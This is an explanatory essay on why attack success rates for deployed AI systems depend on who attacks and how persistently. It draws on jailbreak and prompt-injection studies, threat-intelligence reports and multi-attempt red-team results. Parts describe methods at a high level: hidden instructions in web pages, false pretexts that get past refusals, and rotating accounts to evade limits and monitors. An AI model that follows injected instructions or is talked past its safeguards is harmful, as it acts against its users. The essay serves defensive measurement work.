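# How Attacker Motivation and Boredom Affect Robustness Estimates for Deployed AI

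## Why a failure rate depends on who is attacking

A robustness estimate for a deployed AI system measures how often, or how easily, people can make the system do something its developer has tried to prevent. Developers use these estimates to decide whether a model is fit to release, and governments use them to judge the risk of misuse. The estimate is usually the number of successful attempts to break the system divided by the number of recorded attempts. This rate depends on who attacked the system as well as on the system itself. Someone who tries two or three tricks for fun and then stops will leave a different record from someone who badly wants what the safeguards protect, and the overall rate doesn't separate the two.

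Safeguards are the technical measures AI companies use to prevent users from getting harmful output. The UK AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* (December 2025) describes the common ones: companies train models to refuse malicious requests, run monitors that catch harmful output before the user sees it, and sometimes detect and ban malicious users. A jailbreak is an input that gets a model to give help its safeguards are meant to block. A universal jailbreak is a single technique that works on most or all forbidden requests in a domain such as biological misuse, though testers differ on how many requests count as "most".

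Prompt injection has a different victim, the user of an AI agent. An agent is a model that acts for somebody, for instance by reading their email and using tools. An attacker can hide instructions in the content the agent reads to try to make it act against its own user. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology's glossary (NIST, 2025) calls this indirect prompt injection because the attacker controls a resource the system takes in and doesn't have to type anything into the system. The same glossary defines red teaming as a structured effort to find flaws in an AI system, often by attacking it.

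Most of this work reports an attack success rate, which is the share of attempts, attackers or scenarios that succeed. These units are not interchangeable. Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026) point out in *Comparison requires valid measurement* that published rates mostly count goals rather than attempts, and that researchers differ on how many tries an attacker gets at each goal. One paper they examined reported success rates of 0.89 for its own jailbreak method and 0.31 for a rival. However, it drew 392 responses per harmful request for its own method and counted a success if any one of them was harmful, while the rival got only one response per request.

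If each try succeeds with probability *p*, independently of the others, the chance of at least one success in *K* tries is 1 − (1 − *p*)^*K*. With *p* at 1% and *K* at 392, that chance is 98%. Chouldechova and colleagues also tested 160 requests from an earlier study, which had reported that Llama 2 7B Chat, an open model from Meta, complied with 31% of them on a single try. They repeated each plain request 50 times with the model's randomness turned up and no jailbreak technique, and 83% of the requests succeeded at least once. The two studies used different automated judges, so the comparison is rough, but repeated tries alone probably account for most of the gap.

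*Gandalf the Red* (2025), a paper on defending language-model applications, counts by attacker instead of by attempt. It measures the share of attackers who never get through in their whole session. That share equals one minus the per-attempt success rate only if every attacker makes exactly one attempt.

### What a fixed pattern of use makes possible

Software engineers have stated failure rates for decades, and it is worth seeing why they can. The American National Standards Institute's definition of software reliability, which Aghazadeh-Chakherlou, Guo and colleagues (2025), in *A Hierarchical Imprecise Probability Approach to Reliability Assessment of Large Language Models*, adopt, is the probability of failure-free operation for a specified period in a specified environment. The "specified environment" does most of the work. Engineers describe it with an operational profile, a probability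 distribution over the inputs that users will actually send. The probability of failure on the next input is then a weighted sum:

P(failure) = Σ P(*x*) · fail(*x*)

Here P(*x*) is how often input *x* turns up in use, and fail(*x*) is 1 if the program fails on *x* and 0 if it does not. The program determines fail(*x*), but P(*x*) depends on who is using the program, so two people running identical software can see quite different reliability. This is the theme of *Reliability is a user-specific property of large language models* (Zhao, 2026).

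Zhao's main illustration is an old study of nine large IBM products by the engineer Adams. About a third of the faults in those products would each show up roughly once in 5,000 years of use. Removing a hundred such faults lowers the failure rate by 0.02 a year, while removing a single fault that shows up every five years lowers it by 0.2. So a sensible maintenance team fixes the five-year fault and may never fix the others.

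That advice is sound only while nobody is looking for the rare faults. A fault that ordinary users would meet once in 5,000 years is still in the program, and an attacker can find it and then trigger it repeatedly with the same input *x*. The weight P(*x*) was tiny because ordinary users had no reason to send *x*, but the attacker now chooses it. A long record of operation with few failures reflects the old weights, so it doesn't show how often the program will fail under attack.

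Both of these papers on reliability distinguish it from security. Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues write that security requires analyzing a malicious actor, whereas reliability can be studied in a benign environment. Zhao warns that reliability claims do not replace a separate security argument. Neither paper offers a way to quantify security.

### Effort in place of time

In *Towards Operational Measures of Computer Security* (1993), Littlewood, Brocklehurst and colleagues, who were mostly reliability researchers, tried to develop a security equivalent of a failure rate. They were dissatisfied with the standard grading scheme of the time, the US Defense Department's "Orange Book", which awarded levels for the safeguards that designers had built in. A higher level might well go with better resistance to attack, but nobody could infer from it how a system would behave under attack.

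They first found that they could not measure security by time, as reliability is measured. Reliability figures give the probability that a system will survive a certain number of hours of operation, assuming that a working system is always exposed to failure. A system that nobody attacks can run forever without a deliberate breach, so hours of operation are not a relevant measure. They replaced time with effort, meaning what the attacker puts in. Effort may be money or hours, and it should also reflect the attacker's experience and ability. It includes things the system's owner cannot observe, such as earlier practice on a different system. It also covers bribes, where the chance of success depends on the size of the payment and the attack does not build up over time.

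With effort on the horizontal axis, the mathematics of reliability carries over. Let *E* be the effort at which the next break occurs. The effort-to-break distribution gives, for each amount of effort *e*, the probability that the system is still unbroken after it:

R(*e*) = P(*E* > *e*)

The hazard is the chance of a break in the next small unit of effort, given none so far:

h(*e*) = f(*e*) / R(*e*)

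where f is the probability density of *E*. If the hazard is a constant λ, then R(*e*) = exp(−λ*e*). To take an invented case, a hazard of 0.02 per hour of expert work leaves a 37% chance that the system is unbroken after 50 hours, and about 14% after 100.

Littlewood and colleagues left open whether the hazard is constant. They argued that an attacker will presumably try the most promising ideas first, which lowers the hazard over time, but will also learn from failures, which raises it. The two effects might roughly cancel. They also allowed that R(*e*) might level off above zero, in which case even unlimited effort would sometimes fail.

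Researchers proposed experiments with "tame" attackers, and Brocklehurst, Littlewood and colleagues (1994), in *On measurement of operational security*, described a pilot to test whether effort data could be collected at all. Jonsson and Olovsson (1997), in *A quantitative model of the security intrusion process based on attacker behavior*, later used data from intrusion experiments to suggest that an attack has three phases: attackers learn the system, then work through standard attacks, then have to invent new ones. Breaks should be rare in the first and last phases and much more common in the middle, where the data fitted a constant hazard. A constant hazard allows simple formulas, but this result covers only the phase in which attackers reuse known methods. A determined adversary facing a well-defended system would spend much of their effort in the third phase. Jonsson, Andersson and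 Asmussen, in *An Attempt to Quantitative Modelling of Behavioural Security*, cautioned that attacking can involve planning and strategic reasoning, which a simple random variable in time does not easily describe. They still thought it plausible to model in time how a system behaves under attacks and ordinary faults combined, and they proposed a measure for that.

The case for measuring robustness by attacker effort is, if anything, easier to make for AI systems. The UK AI Security Institute has found a universal jailbreak in every system it has tested, so scoring them as broken or unbroken would rate them all the same. Yet of two systems released six months apart, an expert broke the first in 10 minutes with a publicly known technique, while the second took over 7 hours and a new technique. Other researchers have taken the same approach from cryptography, which has long rated ciphers by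 their "work factor", the computation needed to break them. *Risk Under Pressure* (2026) expresses jailbreak risk as a function of the attacker's computation, and the *AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) rates models by how many dollars a budget-conscious attacker would have to pay.

### Two processes, and the rewards that drive one of them

An owner may want to know the chance of getting through the next year without a break, rather than the chance of withstanding a given amount of effort. Littlewood and colleagues answer that this involves two random processes. The first is how breaks occur as attackers put in effort, which R(*e*) describes. The second is how much effort attackers put in over time. Let A(*t*) be the total effort they have put into attacking this system by time *t*. If that effort does not depend on how the attacks are going, the chance of no break by *t* is the average of R(A(*t*))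 over all the values A(*t*) might take.

They studied only the first process, partly because effort over time is hard to observe and varies greatly from one application to another. They thought the more important reason was conceptual: the ability to resist a stated amount of effort is naturally a property of the system, while an average over whatever efforts attackers happen to make also depends on the attackers and will change when they do, even if nobody touches the system.

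The field failure rate of an AI product is its failure rate in ordinary deployment, averaged over whoever happened to probe the system. Trends in test results also depend on who is attacking. The *International AI Safety Report* noted in a November 2025 update that success rates for prompt injection declined over time as developers improved their training methods. Such a decline is evidence of better systems to the extent that the later attackers were as skilled and persistent as the earlier ones.

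According to Littlewood and colleagues, how much effort an attacker is willing to spend depends on the reward. They list money, curiosity, revenge and personal satisfaction as rewards, and weigh these against what the attacker could lose if the attack is detected. An attacker can gain something before the attack succeeds. For example, someone who has ruled out most of a system's possible passwords has information they could sell. The attacker's reward also has no fixed relation to the loss for the owner, who may not even notice some of the breaks.

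Two types of attacker follow from this, and the difference between them matters more for robustness estimates than any difference in technique. A casual prober tries a few attacks out of curiosity or for fun and stops when interest fades. A motivated adversary wants what a successful break would bring and keeps going while that seems worth the effort. The relevant measure for this second type is the cost to break, which is the lowest expected cost at which anyone could find and exploit a flaw. Casual probers may be plentiful when a product is new and scarce a few months later, while the motivated adversary's reasons for attacking may not change.

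For a public AI system, many small attacks are probably not equivalent to a few large ones, because the people who make small attacks differ from those who make large ones in skill as well as in patience. If effort were interchangeable between people, it would matter much less who was attacking. Littlewood and colleagues described a model in which it is interchangeable. The model has *n* attackers, all alike and independent, who succeed purely at random. If the *i*-th has spent effort *e*ᵢ, the chance that the system is still unbroken is exp(−λΣ*e*ᵢ), which depends only on the total effort. A thousand people spending an hour each would then be as informative as one person spending a thousand hours, and a developer with millions of users could estimate a motivated adversary's chance of success from its usage logs. Littlewood and colleagues called this model "very naïve" and asked whether it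 was reasonable to treat many small attacks as equal to a few large ones.

### An invented example

Suppose, using made-up numbers, that a casual attempt to break an AI system succeeds 1 time in 10,000, a skilled attempt succeeds 1 time in 50, and 99.9% of attempts are casual. Out of a million attempts, 999,000 are casual, and about 100 of them succeed. The other 1,000 are skilled, and 20 of them succeed. The field failure rate is therefore about 120 per million attempts, or 0.012%.

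If one skilled attacker makes 100 independent attempts, the chance of at least one break is 1 − 0.98^100, or about 87%. The same formula gives 1.2% with the field rate. At the field rate, an attacker would need nearly 5,800 attempts for an even chance of success, while the skilled attacker needs 35.

The rate is arithmetically correct. Collecting more of the same data would estimate the 0.012% more precisely but still not reveal the 87%, because quite different mixtures of attackers can produce the same average. The table gives three such mixtures, again with invented numbers. In the second and third, 99.9% of attempts are casual.

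| Who is attacking | Casual success per attempt | Skilled success per attempt | Field failure rate per attempt | Chance that 100 skilled attempts break the system |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone equally able | 0.012% | 0.012% | 0.012% | 1.2% |
| The mixture above | 0.010% | 2% | 0.012% | 87% |
| Weaker casual probers, stronger experts | 0.007% | 5% | 0.012% | 99% |

Boredom can also distort the field rate. Suppose the novelty wears off and nine-tenths of the casual attempts disappear, while the skilled attackers carry on as before. That leaves about 10 casual breaks and 20 skilled ones in 100,900 attempts. Total breaks have fallen by three quarters, but the rate per attempt has risen two and a half times, to 0.03%, so the system could appear more or less robust depending on the measure. Neither the system nor the skilled attacker's 87% has changed.

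The 87% itself leans heavily on the word "independent". A success rate of 1 in 50 could also arise if 2% of skilled attackers had a technique that always worked and the other 98% had nothing. The rate per attempt would be identical, but an attacker drawn at random from that group would succeed 2% of the time whether they made one attempt or a hundred. Real attackers are presumably somewhere in between. Littlewood and colleagues thought full independence too simple, if only because nobody repeats an attack that has just failed. (With a language model people do repeat them, since the same input can get a different response.)

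This effect appears in data from Chouldechova and colleagues, who put 100 harmful requests to two Llama 2 chat models and drew 49 responses to each request at each of many settings. The average success rate of a single response stayed at about 0.2 across most settings. But the share of requests that succeeded at least once in 49 tries rose as the settings became more random, because more requests moved from almost no chance of success to a small one. So even a correct success rate for skilled attempts is not enough to predict how likely a persistent attacker is to succeed, because that also depends on how the chances of success vary across requests and attackers.

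A developer or regulator therefore needs to know the probability that the system is still unbroken after an attacker of a given skill has put in a given amount of effort. Deployment data provide an average over attackers whose skill and effort nobody recorded. Estimating that probability from the average requires outside evidence of who was attacking and how hard they tried.

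## Finding out who probed the system and why

A developer looking for that evidence will usually start with the product's own logs. A typical log records each prompt, the account that sent it, the time, the reply, and whether a safeguard blocked anything. An analyst can count how many attempts an account made at one goal, a rough measure of effort, and check whether the user kept going after a refusal, whether the prompt matches one already circulating online, and whether the user came back on later days. A user who keeps returning to the same forbidden request for two weeks probably wants the answer.

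These signs are easy to misread. A short session may mean that the user got bored or that the first attempt worked, so it makes sense to count attempts up to the first success and to treat accounts that stopped without one separately. Copying a prompt takes almost no effort, but the prompt's chance of success reflects the work of whoever wrote it, which may have taken weeks.

Other information never reaches the log in usable form. One person can open many accounts, and a group can share one. The May 2026 edition of *GTIG AI Threat Tracker*, from the Google Threat Intelligence Group, which follows state and criminal hackers, describes attackers who register accounts automatically and rotate through them to get around usage limits. Attempts per account then greatly understate attempts per person. Littlewood and colleagues pointed out in 1993 that attackers can also practise on another system.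 The log may then show a finished attack as a single try. Monitors mostly catch what their designers expected. The successes they miss are more likely to come from the best attackers, so skilled attackers will tend to look rarer and less successful than they are.

### Why people attack, and how long they keep going

Interviews give the most detailed evidence on motives. For *Summon a Demon and Bind It*, Inie, Stray and Derczynski (2023) interviewed 28 people who attack language models and asked them to demonstrate an attack live if they were willing. The interviews took place in December 2022 and January 2023, just as ChatGPT was making the activity popular. Most participants attacked models in their own time because they were curious or enjoyed it. One said, "Does it need a purpose? It's just fun!" Many also worried about harm and wanted to show that the safeguards were weak. Some did it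 for a living or hoped to, and many mentioned the social credit that comes from posting a good result.

Most non-professional participants estimated that they spent between 15 minutes and an afternoon on each attack, and occasionally a day if they planned to write about it. They had no clear stopping rule and gave up or moved on when the output seemed good enough. Most kept no organised record of their prompts or the replies, so they probably could not have said how many attempts failed before one succeeded.

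Inie and colleagues found their interviewees by contacting the most active participants in online discussions and asking each one for more names. This method finds enthusiasts and misses people who tried one trick and lost interest, so the typical casual prober presumably puts in less effort than the interviewees did. The study also misses criminals, because it defined the activity as non-malicious and because, as the researchers acknowledge, participants were unlikely to disclose anything illegal. The researchers gave no exact counts for most findings because they wanted to map the range of motives, not estimate how common each one is. The study is good evidence that fun and curiosity drive a lot of skilled probing, but it can't show what share of attackers are malicious.

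State-backed hackers are much closer to the motivated adversary, but the first detailed evidence on them showed very little persistence. Google Threat Intelligence Group's *Adversarial Misuse of Generative AI* (January 2025) examined how hacking groups that Google already tracked, from more than 20 countries, used its Gemini assistant. It found no "original or persistent" attempts to attack the model. In a handful of cases, users pasted in public jailbreak prompts with small changes, and these attempts failed. One group tried a different public prompt, was refused, and abandoned the session.

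This is weak evidence that motivated adversaries lack patience. The great majority of the activity was ordinary work such as research, translation and debugging, most of which needed no jailbreak. A group that was refused could also get what it wanted elsewhere. Later in 2025, Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* described a Russian state group whose malware sent its requests to another company's openly available model, and a growing underground market in AI tools for criminals. An abandoned session looks the same in the log whether a hacker switched to another product or a hobbyist got bored.

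The same November 2025 report also shows that at least some state-backed users persist after a refusal and learn from what works. When Gemini refused a request from a China-linked group, the group tried again with a false reason for asking, got useful help, and then reused the approach in many later requests. An Iranian group also met refusals and tried several pretexts.

It's hard to say whether adversaries had become more persistent between the two reports. Both describe selected cases, and neither gives the number of groups that met a refusal or how many of those tried again. Google may have looked harder or picked different examples. It was also reporting on its own safeguards, and on only one product.

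More recent reports add scale and another motive. In the May 2026 report, Google Threat Intelligence Group (GTIG) described a state-sponsored group that sent thousands of repetitive prompts to analyse software vulnerabilities, but did not say how many were attempts to get past a refusal. By November 2026, the *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* described hackers increasingly moving from basic prompting to autonomous systems made up of several AI agents. When software sends the prompts, a long run of attempts is weak evidence of human patience. In February 2026, Google (2026) said it had seen frequent attempts by private companies to extract its models, which it called a type of corporate espionage. It had seen no direct attacks on frontier models by advanced state-backed groups, though it evidently counts such misuse as the vulnerability analysis separately. Nobody in the interviews mentioned commercial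 copying as a reason to probe a model, and this motive does not fade as the novelty wears off.

These reports cover only the people Google caught. In the Iranian case, the hackers gave Gemini a script containing details of their own infrastructure, which helped Google disrupt the campaign. A more careful group would have been less likely to appear in the report.

### Counting attacks from their text

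Larger datasets cover millions of conversations or web pages, but they classify text, so researchers have to guess at the person behind it. *Mass-Scale Analysis of In-the-Wild Conversations Reveals Complexity Bounds on LLM Jailbreaking* (Creo, Castro Fernandez and Cebrian, 2025) pooled 2.2 million conversations from six public datasets. The conversations came from general chatbot use, attack events at the hacker conference DEF CON, and ShareGPT, a site where people posted their chats. Using automated toxicity scores, the researchers labeled a conversation a successful jailbreak if both the user and the model were toxic (36,288 conversations) and an unsuccessful one if only the user was (73,941).

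Creo and colleagues then compared about 104,000 of the conversations on measures of complexity, such as length, variety of vocabulary and how well the text compresses. Jailbreaks were barely more complex than ordinary chat, and 33 of 36 comparisons between conversation types showed negligible differences. The researchers concluded that users are "stuck" at a certain level of complexity, perhaps because of limits on human ingenuity.

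Another explanation is that most of these users had little reason to try harder. The hobbyists in the interviews, who were keener than most, usually stopped within an afternoon. The complexity measures also apply only to the wording of single messages, so they don't show how much effort people spent. A person who sends 500 simple variations looks no more sophisticated than a person who sends one. Creo and colleagues accept that more advanced attackers might exceed the ceiling they observed.

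The labels are a bigger problem for anyone who wants a robustness figure. Dividing successes by all labelled jailbreaks gives 33%, which is the share of conversations with a toxic user in which the model was toxic too, not an attack success rate. Creo and colleagues chose to ignore intent because it is hard to measure, so a user who swears at a chatbot can count as an attacker, while a polite and well-disguised request for dangerous help counts as normal. A motivated adversary has good reason to be polite. If 1% of the 2.1 million conversations labelled normal were polite attacks (an invented figure), the labels would have missed about 21,000 attempts, compared with the 110,000 labelled as jailbreaks.

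The opposite error also occurs. The researchers read samples from the DEF CON and ShareGPT data and found that most conversations were not jailbreak attempts, even though many of these users had come to test the models. Public datasets probably attract testers and deter anyone planning a crime, who would not want strangers reading the conversation.

WildChat was the only dataset suitable for studying trends over time. Its users stayed about equally toxic, but the model's replies became less toxic in June 2023, which Creo and colleagues attribute to model updates. This is better evidence of improvement than a fall in break counts alone would be, although users' persistence may still have changed.

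Prompt injections are easier to count, because people leave them on public web pages. Khodayari, Acharya and colleagues (2026), in *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild*, searched 1.2 billion web addresses, mainly from an October 2025 crawl of the web, for 3,963 telltale phrases. They found 31,206 matches and, after review, confirmed 15,387 as real instructions to AI systems. An unchecked keyword count would have been about twice the confirmed number, because it would have included false matches such as tutorials and news articles about prompt injection.

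Even the confirmed injections come from far fewer people than their number suggests. They sat on 2,042 hosts, one of which had 2,180 of them, and 54 wording templates accounted for 95% of the total. About 80% were in content that the site's own operator had put there. The aims were also milder than the word "attack" implies:

| Apparent aim | Injections |
|---|---|
| Disrupt the AI system or make it produce garbage | 8,894 |
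| Protect personal information or copyrighted content | 4,093 |
| Detect AI bots | 3,096 |
| Unclear | 2,632 |
| Promote a product, page or person | 1,521 |
| Steal data or secrets | 13 |

An injection can have more than one aim, so the rows add up to more than the total. Many site owners were defending their content against automated scraping, and only 13 injections were attempts to steal anything.

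Khodayari and colleagues also looked at how long injections last. Of the affected pages that had an archived copy from a year earlier, 66% already contained an injection then. Text stays on a page without further effort from its author, so this figure doesn't measure an attacker's determination. Because the researchers traced pages backwards from October 2025, they could not find injections that had disappeared by then. By January 2026, about a third of the injections they had found in the visible or hidden elements of a page were gone.

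To test whether the injections worked, the researchers took 100 different ones and had 13 models summarise the pages they came from, in four formats. The models followed the injected instruction in 81 of 5,200 runs, or 1.6%. This is close to a field failure rate, since it averages over whatever people happened to write, mostly with little at stake. It is almost no help in estimating the chances of someone who wants to rob the users of one particular agent, because that person would revise the attack until it worked on that agent.

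Google scanned the same public web archive for its April 2026 post *AI threats in the wild* and also found mostly pranks, attempts to influence search results, and site owners' experiments. The injections it classed as malicious increased by 32% between November 2025 and February 2026, which Google took as a sign of growing interest. The post gives no counts behind the percentage. Because injections are so concentrated, a few sites copying one template could produce a rise of that size, so the number of separate hosts or authors would be more informative.

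Both scans relied on known phrases and largely missed social media and pages behind a login. Neither covered private email. A targeted attack on a company's agent would probably arrive through one of those private channels and avoid the known phrases. Khodayari and colleagues call their count a lower bound. For theft, the true number may be much higher, because the most serious attackers are the most likely to be missing from the count.

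### Sorting attackers into classes

The evidence suggests that most visible probing takes little effort and is often harmless in aim. It doesn't provide a share of motivated adversaries that would apply to other products, so developers have to estimate the mix of motives for their own systems. A reasonable procedure follows.

1. Decide what counts as an attempt and what counts as a success before looking at the results. Group attempts that pursue the same goal.
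2. Group accounts that probably belong to the same person, using payment details, devices, timing and reused text. Keep the ungrouped counts too, since the grouping is partly guesswork.
3. Measure effort up to the first success, in attempts, active hours, days with a return visit and money spent.
4. Judge skill without looking at whether the attack succeeded. Useful signs are whether the user wrote the attack and whether each revision responds to the last refusal. If success itself counts as a sign of skill, the "skilled" class will have a high success rate by definition.
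5. Look for separate evidence of aim. Did the requests converge on one usable result? Did the person do anything with it? List the developer's own testers and bug-bounty participants so that their accounts can stand apart, and keep a class for people whose aim is unknown.
6. Have two people label the same sample independently, without seeing the outcomes, and report how often they disagree. Include conversations that no monitor flagged.
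7. Report successes per attempt and per person for each class. Do this once with the unknowns counted as casual and once with them counted as motivated.

Step 5 is the most likely to go wrong. Google could connect prompts to state-backed groups because it was already tracking those groups by other means, but many developers will have little more than the text of the prompts and some account details. The amount of effort an attacker makes is a poor guide to their aim, because a stubborn hobbyist can keep trying longer than a criminal who has an easier option.

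The table shows what the procedure might produce. Its numbers are invented, and for simplicity each person has one account and everyone's aim is known.

| Class | Accounts | Attempts per account | Total attempts | Successes | Success rate per attempt | Share of all successes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Casual probers | 10,000 | 3 | 30,000 | 30 | 0.1% | 7.5% |
| Hobbyists | 1,000 | 10 | 10,000 | 30 | 0.3% | 7.5% |
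| Professional testers | 80 | 100 | 8,000 | 80 | 1% | 20% |
| Motivated adversaries | 20 | 650 | 13,000 | 260 | 2% | 65% |
| Everyone | 11,100 | 5.5 | 61,000 | 400 | 0.66% | 100% |

Twenty accounts, fewer than 0.2% of the total, produce 65% of the successes. If the developer bans them and their owners stay away, the overall success rate falls from 0.66% to 0.29% with no change to the model.

The same concentration makes these accounts easy to overlook. An analyst who reads 500 accounts chosen at random has about a 40% chance of missing every motivated adversary. The analyst would find them quickly by sampling from successful attempts or giving extra weight to the busiest accounts, but should still read some quiet accounts in case a busy attacker has spread activity across several of them.

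### How misclassification would show

Suppose that ten of the twenty motivated adversaries spread their attempts over new accounts, five per account. Their 6,500 attempts and 130 successes now come from 1,300 accounts that look casual. The casual class's success rate rises from 0.1% to 0.44%, while the rate for the remaining motivated adversaries is still 2%. An unexpectedly high success rate in the casual class is therefore a warning sign that it may include motivated adversaries. The sign is stronger if the successful accounts share wording or appear one after another, because successes by real casual users should be scattered among unrelated people.

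Attackers who practised elsewhere raise the success rate on first attempts. If casual users succeed 0.1% of the time, the first attempts from 10,000 seemingly casual accounts should produce about 10 successes. If they produce 60, some of these users probably arrived with an attack they had already tested.

Mistaking testers for adversaries makes the threat look larger and less capable. In the invented table, moving the 80 professional testers into the motivated class would increase it from 20 accounts to 100 and lower its success rate from 2% to 1.6%. The text of the prompts alone may not be enough to tell testers from adversaries. Google Threat Intelligence Group noted that the China-linked group's prompts would have been harmless from the sort of person the hackers were pretending to be. Behaviour over time can help, because testers tend to cover many unrelated topics and stop when the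 contract ends, while an adversary is more likely to stay with one goal and use the result.

A developer can measure some of these errors by asking its own staff to attack the product from unmarked accounts. Some would attack casually, while others would have a week and several accounts each. The developer can then check how many attempts the monitors flagged and how the analysts classified each person. If the analysts label half of the determined staff "casual", the real casual class probably contains determined attackers too. However, the test depends on how well staff imitate real attackers, and staff may well be easier to spot than a criminal who has spent years avoiding detection.

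## Measuring effort and plotting success against it

A success rate per attempt, even for a single class of attacker, describes only the start of an attack, because motivated adversaries will try again. A developer therefore needs to know how their chance of success grows with effort. That chance is 1 − R(*e*), where R(*e*) is the effort-to-break distribution. Plotting it requires choosing a unit of effort and a definition of success, and either choice can change which of two systems looks safer.

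### What each unit leaves out

| Unit of effort | What it counts | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| Attempts | How often the attacker tried | Preparation, the quality of each try, the risk of getting caught |
| Conversation turns | The length of an exchange with the model | Fresh starts, and work done outside the conversation |
| Expert hours | Skilled labour | Differences in skill, earlier practice, other people's published work |
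| Money | Whatever the attacker has to buy | Unpaid time, free tools, experts who are not for hire |
| Computation | The work done by machines | Human ideas, and whether the attacker can get access at all |

Attempts are the easiest measure of effort to count, but it isn't always obvious what qualifies as an attempt. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) describes a public competition in which 464 people attacked 13 models. Participants could test an attack and see the agent's response as often as they liked before submitting the attack for judging. They made 271,588 tries and 67,634 submissions, of which 8,648 succeeded. The success rate was therefore 3.2% per try or 12.8% per submission.

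Counting attempts also ignores the work behind each one. In *LLMail-Inject*, Abdelnabi, Fay and colleagues (2025) report on a challenge to plant instructions in emails that a simulated AI assistant would read. They later replayed attacks from the challenge on Meta SecAlign, a model trained to resist prompt injection. The replayed attacks succeeded 32% of the time, compared with less than 5% for earlier benchmarks, which were built mostly from templates. Much of the difference presumably comes from the effort people had put into writing the attacks.

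Multi-turn conversations pose a similar problem. A tester could count a twenty-turn conversation as one attempt or as twenty, and the two choices give very different curves. Dziemian and colleagues avoided this by allowing the attacker only one message, so their results don't cover attacks that build up over a conversation.

### One attempt, ten attempts and a hundred

The best-known figures for attack success by number of attempts are for Claude Opus 4.5, which Anthropic released in November 2025. Anthropic's *System Card* (2025) describes a test in which the security firm Gray Swan measured how often prompt injections succeeded. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* reports success rates of 4.7% for one attempt, 33.6% within ten and 63.0% within a hundred, with rates as high as 92% for rival models.

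If the attempts were independent and each succeeded with probability *p*, the chance of at least one success in *k* attempts would again be 1 − (1 − *p*)^*k*. With *p* at 4.7%, this predicts about 38% for ten attempts and 99% for a hundred. The first prediction is slightly too high. The second is far too high, because 37% of attacks had still not succeeded after a hundred attempts, while the formula predicts less than 1%.

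The hazard, which is the chance of a break on the next attempt given none so far, starts at 4.7%. It averages about 3.9% from the second attempt to the tenth and about 0.65% from the eleventh to the hundredth. Some scenarios are easier than others and break early, so the hazard at later attempts is increasingly measured on the hard ones. The model itself probably did not get harder to break during the test.

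To allow for this, let *p* differ between scenarios but stay fixed within each. The success rate after *k* attempts is then the average of 1 − (1 − *p*)^*k* over all the scenarios. A common choice for the spread of *p* is a beta distribution, a flexible curve between 0 and 1 with two parameters, *a* and *b*, and a mean of *a*/(*a* + *b*). The average works out as

P(success within *k*) = 1 − ∏ (*b* + *i*)/(*a* + *b* + *i*), with *i* running from 0 to *k* − 1

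Each factor in the product is the chance that an attempt fails after *i* earlier failures, so the hazard after *i* failures is *a*/(*a* + *b* + *i*). The hazard shrinks with every failure, as it does in the data.

No beta distribution matches the results for one, ten and a hundred attempts all at once. One that matches the results for one and ten attempts has *a* ≈ 1.15 and *b* ≈ 23.4. It predicts 85% for a hundred attempts, which is much closer than 99% but still 22 points too high. One that matches the results for one and a hundred attempts has *a* ≈ 0.37 and *b* ≈ 7.4, and it predicts 27.5% for ten attempts, which is 6 points too low.

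A cruder model does better. In it, 63% of the scenarios have about a 7.5% chance of breaking on each attempt, and the other 37% never break.

| Attempts | Published | Same chance everywhere | Beta, matched at 1 and 10 | Beta, matched at 1 and 100 | 37% never break |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.7% | 4.7% | 4.7% | 4.7% | 4.7% |
| 10 | 33.6% | 38% | 33.6% | 27.5% | 34% |
| 100 | 63.0% | 99% | 85% | 63.0% | 63.0% |
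| 1,000 | not tested | 100% | 99% | 84% | 63% |

Three data points aren't enough to establish that 37% of the scenarios are unbreakable. A statistical model that assumes a small chance of success in those scenarios would fit about as well. But Gray Swan's test design gives some reason to expect a plateau. Its Agent Red Teaming (ART) benchmark consists of attacks that people had refined against various AI models in a competition, and this test used a subset that had worked on several of them. If nothing in that collection breaks a scenario, more attempts from the same collection won't help. The plateau would then reflect the limits of the collection as much as the strength of the AI model. Anthropic expected that determined attackers with time to work on specific weaknesses would do better.

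The definition also affects the 4.7%, which is the success rate of an attack that had already worked elsewhere. An ordinary person's first try would probably do worse. The system card has one chart for indirect prompt injection alone and another that adds direct injection and jailbreaks, which had higher success rates. The Decoder doesn't specify which chart its figures come from. The card doesn't explain how Gray Swan drew the attempts or averaged over scenarios, so the fits above assume that the figures are averages over scenarios with fixed difficulty.

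### Why a few attempts say little about many

Suppose a developer knows only that 4.7% of single attempts succeed, and that each scenario has its own fixed chance of breaking. The success rate at a hundred attempts could be anywhere from 4.7%, if a few scenarios always break and the rest never do, to 99%, if all scenarios have the same chance of breaking. Knowing the success rate at ten attempts as well narrows the range only to between about 61% and 98%. The published rate of 63.0% is near the bottom of that range, but the developer could not have predicted this from the results for one and ten attempts.

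These limits also assume that the attacker doesn't learn. An attacker who improves with each failure can exceed even the upper limit. In the competition that Dziemian and colleagues ran, successful attacks on most models accumulated roughly in proportion to attempts, but for several models the count rose more steeply between about 4,000 and 9,000 attempts. The researchers think participants may have discovered effective attacks and then reused them. A curve fitted to the first 3,000 attempts would not have predicted the steeper rise.

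The steady growth in that competition is consistent with the falling hazard in the ART results because the two curves measure different things. Dziemian and colleagues counted every successful attack, including repeated breaks of the same scenario, while a success-by-attempts curve includes only the first success. An attacker who finds one weak scenario can keep breaking it at a constant rate without making progress on the others.

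### Anthropic's results by setting

Anthropic tested Opus 4.5 in coding and computer use with Shade, an automated attacker from Gray Swan that revises its attacks. When Opus 4.5 worked as a coding agent without extended thinking (a mode in which the model reasons at length before it answers), a single attempt succeeded 0.7% of the time. At least one of 200 attempts succeeded in 17.5% of scenarios, so even an attacker that adapts can fail in most of them. If the attempts had been independent, each with a 0.7% chance of success, the figure for 200 attempts would have been 75%.

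Attack success rates for Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, depended heavily on what the agent was doing. VentureBeat reported that attacks in a constrained coding environment never succeeded in 200 attempts. When the model operated a computer through its graphical interface, with extended thinking on, a single attempt succeeded 17.8% of the time. Within 200 attempts, the rate rose to 78.6%, or 57.1% with additional safeguards. A single robustness figure for Opus 4.6 would therefore mean very little, and an average of the two settings would mislead a company that deploys the model in only one of them.

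Comparing successive models is also risky. Opus 4.5 with extended thinking withstood all 200 attempts in computer use, even without extra safeguards. Anthropic then said it would develop stronger attacks, so we can't tell from the percentages alone whether the jump to 78.6% for the next model reflects a better attacker or a worse model.

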